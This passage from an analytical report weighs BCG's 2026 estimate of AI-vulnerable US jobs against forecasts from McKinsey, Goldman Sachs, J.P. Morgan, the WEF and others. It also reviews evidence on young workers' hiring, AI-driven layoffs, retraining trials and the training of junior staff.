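SIEPR reports that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls in response to such objections, the decline was not notable until 2024. By then AI was better and more companies were using it, which makes an effect more plausible. However, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote that the estimates that account for changes in each firm's hiring had become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. They now emphasize the simple 19% gap,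 which they say does not prove AI is the cause.

#### Does the gap exist outside the sample?

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey. The survey's figure was not statistically different from zero.

The two sources agree for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers did better than others in the national survey. Part of that disagreement comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights respondents. Some young people may also have found jobs at small or new firms that the ADP sample leaves out. The gap is therefore probably real in the white-collar industries where BCG expects AI to matter most,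 but 19% is too high for the country as a whole.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many graduates are looking for their first job. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by almost 2 percentage points, but this wider measure had not increased significantly either.

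This is compatible with a hiring gap. A graduate who can't find work as a junior analyst and takes a job in a café counts as employed, so employment in the exposed occupation can fall without unemployment rising. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work, so remote work remains a possible explanation.

Young people without degrees are struggling too, though many work in occupations with little AI exposure. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* found that employment rates had grown more slowly for young adults at every level of education than for other workers. The St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) points to a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which companies keep their staff but hire few newcomers. However, another article from the same bank, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape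 Outcomes for Young Workers*, attributes a third of the rise in young workers' unemployment rate to AI-related changes in job demand.

A general slowdown and AI could both be reducing hiring, and a slowdown would make AI's effect harder to detect. A company that has already stopped hiring can leave junior posts empty while it finds out whether AI can do the work.

### Junior and senior jobs in divergent roles

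The pattern in the payroll data closely resembles BCG's prediction for divergent roles, such as insurance sales agents. Emerson and colleagues expected AI to take over the structured tasks of junior staff first, while senior responsibilities would persist and might grow.

Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, found a similar split with Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London. They used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, covering January 2021 to March 2026. At companies that adopted AI, the number of senior employees rose 6.7% over five years and that of junior employees fell 3%, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). Those companies also added more jobs overall than companies without AI.

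At those rates, a divergent role with 40,000 junior and 60,000 senior jobs would have 38,800 junior and about 64,000 senior jobs after five years, so its total employment would grow by almost 3%. If the role had an automation potential of 60%, BCG's formula would count at least 30,000 of the original 100,000 jobs as vulnerable.

The growth at companies that adopted AI may not extend to the role as a whole. Successful companies are more likely to adopt AI, and they may grow by taking customers from competitors, which then cut jobs. Most of the data also predate the AI agents of 2026. But the fall in junior employment is harder to dismiss, because it happened at companies that were otherwise expanding.

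BCG described a gap between junior and senior staff as a feature of the divergent segment, which covers 12% of jobs, but the gap also extends well beyond that segment. Young workers have lost ground in customer service, which BCG put in the substituted segment, and in software, which it put in the amplified one. Employers seem to be favoring senior staff over junior staff across much of the white-collar economy.

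## Comparing the estimate with other forecasts

Employment data up to 2026 can't show whether BCG's estimate for 2031 is right, but the estimate can be compared with other forecasts. Those forecasts seem to disagree with one another. McKinsey expects automation to do the work of 36 million US jobs by 2035, while employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum expect AI to add 400,000 jobs worldwide by 2032.

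Most of these forecasts count different things. Goldman Sachs's latest figure counts displaced workers. It comes from a note by its economist Joseph Briggs, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's figure covers office and other knowledge jobs in a scenario described in webindia123's *AI may put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk globally* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) draws on the expectations of more than 1,500 large employers in 55 economies.

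Before BCG published its estimate, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that 40% of the world's jobs are exposed to AI, a figure the BCG Henderson Institute cited in a March 2025 article. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also predicted much larger losses. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, discusses his prediction.

| Forecast | What it counts | Result | Period | Gross or net | AI assumed |
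| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCG, vulnerable | US jobs | 10% to 15% (16.5 to 25 million) | By 2031 or later | Mostly gross | Leading models of early 2026 |
| BCG, reshaped | US jobs that remain but change | 50% to 55% | By 2028 or 2029 | Neither | Leading models of early 2026 |
| McKinsey, automation | US work, converted into full-time jobs | 36 million | By 2035 | Gross | AI and other automation, as employers adopt it |
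| McKinsey, transitions | US workers who must change occupation | 11 million (6 to 16 million) | By 2035 | Net within each occupation | AI and other automation, as employers adopt it |
| Goldman Sachs | US workers displaced | Up to 9% (about 15 million) | About a decade | Gross | AI that eventually raises productivity by 15% |
| J.P. Morgan | Knowledge jobs worldwide | 24 million, of which perhaps 16 million in the US | Five years | Gross | AI that does the work at half the cost |
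| World Economic Forum, AI only | Jobs worldwide | 18 million lost, 19 million created | By 2032 | Both | Whatever employers expect |
| IMF | Jobs worldwide that AI could affect | 40% | No date | Neither | AI in general |
| Amodei | Entry-level white-collar jobs, and unemployment | Half of those jobs, and 10% to 20% unemployment | One to five years from May 2025 | Gross for jobs, net for unemployment | AI that keeps improving fast |

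The periods differ so much that the totals are hard to compare. Dividing each loss by the number of years gives a rough common scale:

| Estimate | Share of jobs a year |
| --- | --- |
| BCG, if the losses take five years | 2% to 3% |
| McKinsey, automated work | 2.2% |
| J.P. Morgan, US part | 2% |
| BCG, if the losses take ten years | 1% to 1.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | 0.9% |
| McKinsey, workers changing occupation | 0.4% to 1% |
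| World Economic Forum, AI only, worldwide | 0.2% |

(The McKinsey rows use BCG's total of 165 million US jobs and a ten-year period.)

BCG is therefore near the top if its losses arrive in five years and in the middle if they take ten.

### McKinsey's 36 million

McKinsey's forecast is the most similar in kind to BCG's, and it shows how much definitions matter. According to Ramírez and colleagues, AI and other automation could cut US labor demand by the equivalent of 36 million jobs by 2035. Growth could add more than 40 million. *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) gives the figure as about 41 million. About 11 million workers, or 7% of current employees, might have to change occupation.

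Suppose an invented occupation has 100,000 workers. By 2035, automation has taken over work that 45,000 of them would have done, but customers want more of what they produce, which creates work for another 30,000. In simplified form, McKinsey would add 45,000 to its 36 million, 30,000 to its 40 million, and only the remaining 15,000 to its 11 million. If BCG gave the role an automation potential of 45%, it would count 45,000 vulnerable jobs for a substituted role, at least 22,500 for a divergent one, and none for an amplified or rebalanced one.

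McKinsey's forecast of job losses is higher than BCG's range of 16.5 million to 25 million if one uses McKinsey's figure of 36 million, and lower if one uses its figure of 11 million. The 36 million is the better match for BCG's estimate because neither subtracts jobs that appear elsewhere in the economy.

The different time periods alone can account for the gap between the McKinsey and BCG estimates. If automation reduces labor demand evenly over McKinsey's ten-year period, it will have replaced the equivalent of 18 million jobs after five years. That is 10.9% of 165 million jobs, well inside BCG's range.

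But McKinsey also includes other kinds of automation, while BCG left out all robotics except self-driving vehicles. McKinsey counts work automated in any occupation, while BCG counts losses only in the substituted and divergent segments. If roles above BCG's 40% line have an average potential of 60% and roles below it are at the midpoints of their bands, those two segments contain less than two fifths of the work that BCG thinks AI can do. If McKinsey restricted its count in the same ways, its five-year figure would be lower than 18 million and quite possibly below BCG's minimum.

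The remaining difference is a real disagreement about adoption. An earlier McKinsey report estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, according to eWeek's *AI Could Automate Half of US Jobs*. The 36 million is about 22% of jobs, so McKinsey expects less than two fifths of the automatable work to reduce labor demand by 2035. BCG's formula counts all of the automation potential in substituted roles as lost jobs. McKinsey also varied the pace of adoption to get its range of 6 to 16 million, whereas BCG wrote that its model can't solve for that pace. McKinsey handles adoption better, though its adoption rates are still assumptions.

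McKinsey's 40 million new jobs are less certain than its 36 million losses. The new jobs include care for an aging population, construction, work in the AI industry, and jobs that Ramírez and colleagues said nobody can yet imagine. Aging also shrinks the workforce, so McKinsey expects the US to have more jobs in 2035 than today but fewer workers. Many of the new jobs would appear with or without AI, so the total doesn't show that AI creates more work than it removes. BCG's figure leaves out this job growth. If McKinsey is even roughly right about it, the economy could lose 25 million jobs to AI and still be short of workers.

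### "Reinvention" and "reshaping"

McKinsey estimates that more than 70% of workers could need some reinvention, compared with BCG's estimate of 50% to 55%. Most of the gap exists because McKinsey includes workers who lose their jobs, while BCG excludes vulnerable jobs. Including those jobs would raise BCG's total to 66%.

McKinsey and BCG also use different criteria. McKinsey counts a worker if new tasks may take more than 15% of her time. BCG counts a job if AI could do more than 25% of the work, though in roles above 40% it counts only the jobs that survive. If AI did 30% of a lab technician's work and she spent the freed time running more of the same lab tests, BCG would count her job as reshaped, but McKinsey would not count her because she has no new tasks. A teacher who spends a fifth of his week dealing with homework that chatbots wrote could meet McKinsey's criterion but not BCG's.

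The remaining 4 points could easily come from the cutoffs. If BCG's limited-exposure jobs are spread evenly between 0% and 25%, lowering the cutoff to 22% would bring BCG's total to 70%. The two firms therefore agree fairly well on how many jobs AI will change in some way, but McKinsey's figure is for 2035, while BCG expects the reshaping to happen by 2028 or 2029.

### Goldman Sachs on recessions

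Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3%. Together these make 12%, the middle of BCG's range, but over a longer period. In June he said the 9% would be 15 million workers over a decade. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman has counted 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI so far, or 1.4% of the 15 million.

Briggs's estimate has been rising. In August 2025, he and a colleague put displacement at 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%. They assumed the same 15% productivity gain that he uses now, so greater optimism about AI's effect on the economy can't explain the increase. Briggs has also changed how he describes the 15 million workers. In June, he first said the economy would reallocate them to new positions, and in October he called them displaced, as Lichtenberg pointed out.

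Goldman's main contribution is on the timing of job losses. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, then held steady without recovering when the economy grew. In 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. At that rate, a recession that raised unemployment by 3 points would eliminate an extra 12% of jobs in those occupations.

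BCG leaves recessions out of its analysis, but if Briggs is right, they largely determine when the jobs it considers vulnerable will disappear. A recession in 2028 could cause many of the losses sooner, before AI can do all the work. If the economy keeps growing until 2033, employers may still employ most of those workers in 2031. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman does not forecast a recession for 2027 and expects AI to displace more workers only in later years.

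### J.P. Morgan's scenario

J.P. Morgan based its job estimate on projected AI spending. In the bank's scenario, companies spend about $2.4 trillion a year on AI by the early 2030s, half of it to replace labor, according to bdnews24's *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* (2026). The scenario also has AI costing half as much as the workers it replaces, so the $1.2 trillion would replace $2.4 trillion of labor costs, or $100,000 for each of 24 million jobs.

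That is high for an average knowledge worker worldwide. At $60,000 each, the same spending would replace 40 million jobs. The US figure also assumes that two thirds of the losses fall in the US. If half did, the US would lose 12 million jobs rather than 16 million, or about 7% instead of 10%.

According to Open Magazine's *AI Could Put 24 Million Jobs at Risk in Five Years* (2026), the bank called the scenario illustrative and thought AI was more likely to change the tasks within jobs. It also expected employers to make many of the cuts by leaving roles unfilled. This fits BCG's account and the payroll data on young workers.

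The similarity of the forecasters' totals is only weak evidence that they are right. BCG's total is 10% to 15%, Goldman's is 9% plus 3%, J.P. Morgan's is about 10% for the US, and McKinsey's pace gives 11% after five years. But J.P. Morgan's total comes from round numbers the bank picked (a half, a half and two thirds), and forecasters are more likely to publish a result that looks reasonable beside everyone else's. J.P. Morgan Private Bank, another arm of the same company, instead asked a language model and got a forecast that AI would displace 3% to 6% of the US workforce in one to three years and another 10% to 15% over the next decade. The model was presumably trained on many such forecasts, so its output adds no evidence. Professional forecasters also see one another's work, so the same problem affects their estimates to a lesser degree.

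### What employers expect

The World Economic Forum projects a net gain of 89 million jobs by 2032, with 217 million created and 128 million displaced. These totals reflect five broad trends, including population growth and climate policy, so they don't isolate AI's effect. Euronews' *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026) describes AI's net effect as close to zero. *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that AI creates about 19 million jobs and displaces 18 million.

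The 89 million jobs are 6% of those covered, so the total is about 1.5 billion. AI would therefore displace around 1.2% of jobs, roughly a tenth of BCG's share. Geography explains part of the difference, since the world has far more farm work than the US does, and employers expect agricultural workers to gain the most jobs of any occupation.

The survey also misses jobs that will be lost when new competitors take a company's customers, because the company can report only how many people it plans to employ. Employers aren't always good at predicting their own use of AI either. US businesses adopted it slightly faster than they had told the Census Bureau they would.

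Like BCG, the employers expect AI to change far more jobs than it eliminates. They expect it to play a part in 79% of roles by 2032 and 40% of workers' core skills to change. They also expect it to displace very few jobs, although they may be wrong about that.

### Forecasts of much larger losses

In May 2025, Amodei warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all junior white-collar jobs and leave 10% to 20% of the workforce unemployed, as Lichtenberg recalled. The numbers of people are similar to those in BCG's estimate, although Amodei's forecast looks far more extreme. If 4% of a workforce of 165 million would be unemployed anyway, his range means 10 to 26 million additional unemployed people. BCG's 16.5 to 25 million lost jobs would raise unemployment by a similar amount if none of those workers found another job.

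BCG and Amodei differ most on job creation. BCG expects AI to create a meaningful number of jobs, though it did not estimate how many. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses, Tawil reports. Amodei's dates are also earlier, running from May 2026 to May 2030. He expects AI to keep improving, while BCG assumes it stays at its early 2026 level.

So far his forecast is not on track. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen by about 11% since 2022, far short of the half he predicted, and new claims for unemployment benefits were at a record low in November 2026. But the forecast period has more than three years left, and AI has improved very quickly since he made the prediction.

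Senator Bernie Sanders' office warned in a report that AI could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years. Even if AI eliminated every job in every role above BCG's 40% threshold, 71 million jobs would be lost. A loss of 100 million would therefore take much more capable AI, robots, or both.

Tawil traces most of the disagreement among forecasters to two questions: how soon AI can do most white-collar work and spread through the economy, and how strongly it creates new jobs. BCG's model doesn't resolve either question, because BCG holds AI's abilities constant, relies on judgment for the speed of adoption, and leaves out most job creation. Someone could accept all of BCG's task scores and still agree with Amodei or expect the change to take several decades.

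### What happened to the 47%

The most famous forecast of this kind is by Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. In 2013, they estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within "a decade or two". The BCG Henderson Institute noted that a decade later, the US had 17 million more jobs.

Total employment is a weaker test of Frey and Osborne's estimate than it looks, because they estimated which jobs computers could take over, not how many jobs the country would have. Total employment can grow while millions of people lose their jobs, because other employers are hiring. The later end of their period, 20 years from 2013, is also still ahead, in 2033.

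A fairer test is what happened to the occupations Frey and Osborne considered most at risk. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, did this for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. Frey and Osborne had given each of these at least a 97% probability of automation. Employment in the group grew by 19% in the seven years after their paper appeared in a journal in 2017. It had doubled since 1990, from 0.6 million to 1.2 million, even though accounting software spread over that period.

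The 1.2 million figure seems to be the number of people working at accounting firms and similar businesses. If so, it includes those firms' receptionists but not a bookkeeper at a furniture factory, whose job may have been lost to software. A factory that replaced its bookkeeper with an outside firm would even raise the count. Still, that much growth is hard to reconcile with a 97% chance of automation "relatively soon".

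BCG's method largely avoids this error. Its first step gives a result much like Frey and Osborne's, with 43% of jobs above the 40% line. BCG then considers whether AI replaces the worker and whether demand can grow, which reduces the 43% to between 10% and 15%. Applying the same reduction to Frey and Osborne's 47% would have given 11% to 16%, which is much more believable for the years since 2013.

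The smaller number is also harder to disprove. Gross losses of 11% to 16% over a decade would be compatible with 17 million additional jobs. Higher US employment in 2031 than in 2026 would not refute BCG's estimate either. Testing the estimate will require comparing employment in the roles BCG named, such as call center representatives, with employment in similar roles that it expected to survive.

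### Earlier forecasts from McKinsey

McKinsey has made similar forecasts for years, but the target dates of the best-known ones have not arrived. In 2017, it estimated that between 75 million and 375 million people worldwide might have to change occupational category by 2030 (range cited in an interview published by Job Market Monitor, 2018). The upper figure is five times the lower one, so the forecast will be hard to prove wrong.

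In 2023, McKinsey forecast 12 million occupational changes in the US by 2030. Its new figure, which Gioino described as close to the earlier one, is 11 million by 2035. McKinsey has therefore cut its expected pace by about a third, from 1.7 million changes a year over seven years to 1.1 million a year over ten. AI improved enormously in the three years between the forecasts, so McKinsey's estimates evidently depend on much more than what AI can do.

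Predictions without dates are even harder to disprove. The economist Wassily Leontief concluded in 1983 that human labor would go the way of the horse, "first diminished and then eliminated", as the BCG Henderson Institute (2024) recalled. Four decades of job growth are evidence against his prediction, but it could still come true.

### What the institute wrote a year earlier

In March 2025, the BCG Henderson Institute wrote in an article on mass unemployment that there were "too many unknowns to take forecasts of employment doom too seriously". Thirteen months later, the institute published its estimate that AI will reshape half of US jobs.

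The two positions could be consistent if the new model had dealt with the unknowns. The earlier article named these:

- **How fast, how widely and how deeply businesses adopt AI.** The 2026 model doesn't address this. Its formula assumes that employers use all of AI's potential in substituted roles.
- **How higher productivity affects demand for services.** The model does address this, through its step on demand expandability, though BCG measured demand for whole industries and applied it to roles.
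- **When the losses happen.** BCG gave dates, but they come from its experience with clients and not from the model.
- **Where they happen.** BCG gave only national figures, so a city with several large call centers gets the same 10% to 15% as a farming county.

The model therefore reduces the uncertainty about one unknown but does little to resolve the others. In BCG's defense, the 2025 article was about predictions of doom, and BCG explicitly declined to forecast unemployment in the 2026 report. But estimating that AI could eliminate up to 25 million jobs requires the same information about adoption and timing as the forecasts the institute warned against.

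### Should anyone make these forecasts?

The National Academies would probably say that BCG should not have made this estimate. In their report, they call consultancies' forecasts of AI's effect on total labor demand "highly speculative" and say the press reports them "credulously". The coverage of BCG's estimate supports the complaint about the press, because it left out hedges and changed dates. Consultancies also tend to sell help with the changes they predict, as BCG does.

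More fundamentally, the National Academies argue that counting jobs misses much of what technology does to workers. They think the more relevant question is whether AI makes people's expertise more or less valuable. London taxi drivers spent years memorizing the city's streets, and then satellite navigation let anyone with a phone find the way. There are as many of these drivers as ever, but their earnings fell by about 10% when Uber arrived. BCG's formula would show no loss here because it cannot represent a job that survives at lower pay, although BCG mentioned pressure on wages in substituted roles.

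A reasonable reply is that people who plan need some number, and that speculation with stated assumptions is better than a prediction made without a reason. A college deciding how many bookkeepers to train has to assume something about the demand for them in 2031. If it ignores every forecast and keeps its classes the same size, it is in effect predicting that demand won't change, without giving a reason.

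BCG's estimate also has an advantage over many other forecasts because outsiders can examine and adjust its parts. Anyone who thinks AI will replace content marketers can reclassify the rebalanced roles and see the total rise by about 8 points. Readers can't make a similar adjustment to a forecast based on the expectations of 1,500 employers. But BCG published no task scores, elasticities or list of roles by segment, so outsiders can check its arithmetic and test its assumptions but can't check most of its inputs.

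## Using the estimate to plan for workers

Emerson and colleagues made four recommendations to chief executives:

1. Plan the workforce as part of the company's strategy. BCG warned against copying another company's layoffs, because its mix of work may be different.
2. Use AI to redesign work, not only to cut costs. Savings from layoffs are easy to show, so BCG suggested new measures of productivity, such as revenue per employee.
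3. Put retraining and moves to other jobs at the center of the plan. BCG expects workers to need retraining more than once.
4. Tell staff what AI is for. If a company starts with the roles AI can most easily replace, BCG warned, employees elsewhere may see AI as a threat and resist it.

It also gave advice for the five segments that it expects AI to affect.

| Segment | BCG's advice |
| --- | --- |
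| Amplified | Keep and develop these people, redesign how teams work with AI, and watch for mental overload |
| Rebalanced | Automate the repetitive parts and spend the saved time on more valuable work |
| Divergent | Keep entry-level openings and build faster routes to senior jobs |
| Substituted | Rebuild the whole process around AI agents, and plan new jobs for the staff at the same time |
| Enabled | Standardize AI tools, teach everyone to use them, and set clear expectations |

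This advice depends on the claims that companies suffer when they cut more staff than AI can replace and that retraining can move people out of shrinking roles. BCG cited no evidence for either claim.

### Cutting staff before AI can do the work

BCG wrote that companies that cut too far "will see productivity drop, institutional knowledge disappear, and critical talent walk away". Evidence from other researchers supports only part of this prediction.

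Many companies cut jobs in anticipation of AI. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that 39% of them had made small or moderate cuts for this reason and 21% had made large ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already installed.

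Cutting jobs early isn't always a mistake. AI improved so much during 2026 that a company that cut jobs in January may well have got the better software it expected by autumn, but it was short-staffed until then. Fortune (2026) reported that the director of a survey of chief financial officers described AI's productivity gains in March as still more of a wish than a fact.

Gartner (2026) looked at whether companies that cut jobs get better results from AI. It surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, and the share was nearly the same whether returns from the technology were high or poor. Gartner concluded that layoffs don't produce returns. Its result doesn't support BCG's prediction either, because if cuts did serious damage, they should have been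 more common at the companies with poor returns.

BCG's claim is about cutting too much, but Gartner's published figure counts any reduction, so a company that cut 1% of its staff is counted the same as one that cut 30%. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) quotes a Gartner analyst who thought many of the cuts were small and one-time.

The best evidence of harm concerns morale. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, describes research on hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies, and on millions of employees' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor. After a company announced layoffs because of AI, its employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative. Companies whose employees were more negative about AI were also less productive.

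Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, concludes that such layoffs defeat their own purpose. But morale and productivity are only correlated, and good management may raise both. Share prices barely moved on average after the announcements, so investors apparently expected no large gain or loss.

Layoffs can have a lasting effect on morale. Glassdoor's *Layoffs cast a long shadow*, which covers layoffs in general, found that words expressing anxiety appeared 67% more often in reviews in the first year after a layoff than before it, and 90% more often in the second year.

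*AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, by Hoque, Davenport and Scade, says that early AI layoffs exposed gaps in what organizations knew and that some employers reversed them, as some call centers did. BCG's claim that key people leave has the least support, because reviews that express anxiety don't show that anyone resigned. A company planning layoffs has good reason to doubt that they will benefit it, but weaker reason to expect productivity to fall.

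### What to tell employees

BCG wants executives to tell employees that if they learn new skills, AI "in most roles will be about value creation, not displacement". This message fits BCG's numbers for most roles, but not for call centers, where BCG's formula classifies more than 40% of jobs as vulnerable. A company that tells its call center staff this will mislead many of them.

Employees may well notice if a company's claims about AI don't match what it does. They can check those claims against their own daily work, as a source told Axios for *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026). Angelo cites a survey of nearly 4,000 workers in which 82% of executives said their company provides AI tools that help them do their jobs better, compared with 38% of employees who don't manage anyone.

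In *Mixed Signals*, a Columbia Business School research brief, Cai recommends that companies explain how roles will change and which new skills they will value. To be honest with workers in substituted roles, a company also has to tell them that there will be fewer jobs and what it will do for them.

### Whether retraining works

Researchers have tested job training programs in randomized trials, which use a lottery to decide who gets access. Because those who get access and those who don't differ only by chance, a later difference in their earnings is probably due to the program.

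Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) reports on a national trial of two large federal programs in 28 randomly chosen areas. One group of job seekers could use only the basic services that job centers offer everyone. A second group could also get help from staff, such as one-on-one advice, and a third could get that help plus federal money for training.

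Over the next 30 months, access to training money made no significant difference to earnings or employment. But the trial could hardly have detected a difference, because half of the people with access to the money took a course, compared with 41% of those with staff help alone, who paid for it in other ways. If training raised a trainee's pay by 10%, average pay in the two groups would have differed by less than 1%. Wilson (2019), writing for the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for more training, stressed that the study reached no conclusion about vocational training.

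Help from staff raised earnings by 7% over three years according to official records, and by 20% over 30 months according to surveys. Job seekers who got this help received only about 27 more minutes of one-on-one help than those with basic services, so the lower figure is easier to believe. Only about 40% of people who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it.

Programs that train people for a single industry with strong demand have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomized evaluations of eight such programs, with 6,465 participants. In the year after training, people who won a place earned 14% to 38% more than those who did not. In the three evaluations with long follow-ups, they still earned 12% to 34% more five to eleven years after enrolling. Most of the gain came from better-paid jobs, not from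 more people having jobs.

Results varied by provider. Per Scholas, which trains people in New York for IT jobs, had a net cost of about $4,500 per person and raised earnings by about $28,700 over five years. St. Nick's Alliance, also in New York, cost about $7,500 and had little effect on earnings.

The programs also screened applicants. Applicants to the program that included these two providers had to attend interviews, pass tests such as a drug test, and show a minimum level of reading and math. The lottery took place after the screening, so the gains are real for people who passed it, but a less prepared or less motivated group might gain less. Across the trials, most participants had no degree and were out of work when they applied. A course that leads to a $20-an-hour job would not replace the much higher salary of a laid-off financial analyst.

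The new jobs also have to last. Per Scholas had the best results of the four providers in its latest trial, but BCG put IT support technicians in the divergent segment and thinks their entry-level work may decline. Per Scholas has adapted before, moving from computer repair in the early 2000s to a wider range of IT skills a decade later, and its graduates' earnings rose substantially with both programs.

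In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied workers who more closely resemble those in BCG's substituted roles. Their data on federally funded training from 2012 to 2024 include many customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025). They compared trainees with similar people who got only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training added about $1,000 a quarter to earnings before 2020 and about $3,000 in 2022 to 2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work.

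This is encouraging, but people weren't randomly assigned to the training, so part of the difference may reflect who chose to sign up. The national trial found no clear gain from federal training early in the same period.

Retraining can also help one worker at another's expense. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which young people who got help finding work took jobs that others would have filled, mainly where unemployment was high. If AI eliminated millions of jobs during a recession, many retrained workers would compete for the same openings.

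### Earnings after a layoff

Layoffs can reduce workers' pay for years. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied people in Pennsylvania who had been with their employer for at least six years and lost their jobs at struggling companies in the 1980s. These workers' long-term losses averaged 25% of earnings a year, and were large even for those who found jobs at similar companies.

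The losses are greater when jobs are scarce. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) found that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the long run, compared with 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%.

Suppose a layoff cuts a worker's pay by 25%, from $50,000 to $37,500, and she then joins a training program. The smallest long-term gain found in the trials, 12%, would raise her pay to $42,000. The largest, 34%, would raise it to $50,250, barely more than she earned before. Moving her to a new job before the layoff would usually be better, which supports BCG's advice to plan such moves while the company is still installing the AI.

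### Routes to growing jobs

Ramírez and colleagues at McKinsey rated how easily workers could move to growing occupations. They called a route "direct" if it requires little retraining and no pay cut, "winding" if it requires more new skills or lower pay, and "unpaved" if it involves large skill gaps, lower wages or additional credentials.

Only about one in seven workers has a direct route, and almost half may face an unpaved one. If those shares hold for the 11 million people McKinsey expects to have to change occupation, about 1.6 million have a direct route and around 5 million an unpaved one. The pace would be about 770,000 changes a year, or 3.6 times the historical rate, according to Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*. (Ten years at that pace gives 7.7 million changes, not 11 million, and Estrada doesn't explain the difference.)

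Many of the growing jobs are in health care, construction and management, while office support and retail are shrinking. The law requires a credential for 38% of growing jobs, and employers merely prefer one for another 47%. A company with a shrinking call center could therefore start by moving workers into its own vacancies and dropping any degree requirement that the work doesn't need.

### Who will train the next senior staff?

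BCG's advice to keep hiring juniors in divergent roles may be the hardest to follow. The senior jobs that BCG expects to survive need judgment that people usually develop by doing the work AI is now taking over. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that companies that stop hiring beginners save money now but reduce the future supply of experienced workers.

An individual company can avoid the shortage by hiring senior workers whom other companies have trained. The economist Gary Becker argued that companies won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the trained worker. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that employers got around this by having juniors do routine work that paid for their training. A law firm, for example, could charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts.

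As an example with invented figures, suppose two law firms must each spend $100,000 to pay and train a junior. Once trained, she is worth $150,000 more than her salary to whichever firm employs her. Half of all juniors move to the other firm after training, so the firm that trains one expects to get $75,000 of that value.

| | Before AI | After AI takes the routine work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income from the junior's routine work | $80,000 | $0 |
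| Net cost of training her | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected result for the firm that trains her | $55,000 gain | $25,000 loss |
| Result for both firms together | $130,000 gain | $50,000 gain |

Training is still worthwhile for the two firms together, but each does better if it leaves the training to the other. If neither trains anyone, they will have no new seniors to hire.

The junior could make up the difference by accepting lower pay, but few young people can afford to work for almost nothing. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds a model in which beginners can't borrow against their future earnings, so they exchange their labor for training. Better entry-level automation makes that labor less valuable. Even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, growth can slow if the best experts use AI instead of juniors, because those juniors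 then learn from weaker experts and later have less to teach.

AI could instead save experts so much supervision time that they take on more projects and more juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the loss of junior positions better, and employers have already hired fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo calculate when training workers is still profitable. AI takes work that juniors used to do but can make trained experts more productive, which Rayo described to Kellogg Insight (2026) as a race between the two effects. The outcome depends on how much a fully trained worker produces compared with a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained worker produces more than about 2.7 times as much (the mathematical constant *e*), training is at least as profitable as before. Below that ratio, training periods get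 shorter, and further advances in AI could make such careers unprofitable.

BCG expects companies to redefine junior jobs so that beginners check AI's work and handle exceptions earlier in their careers. But someone who has never decided an insurance claim may not notice when AI decides one badly.

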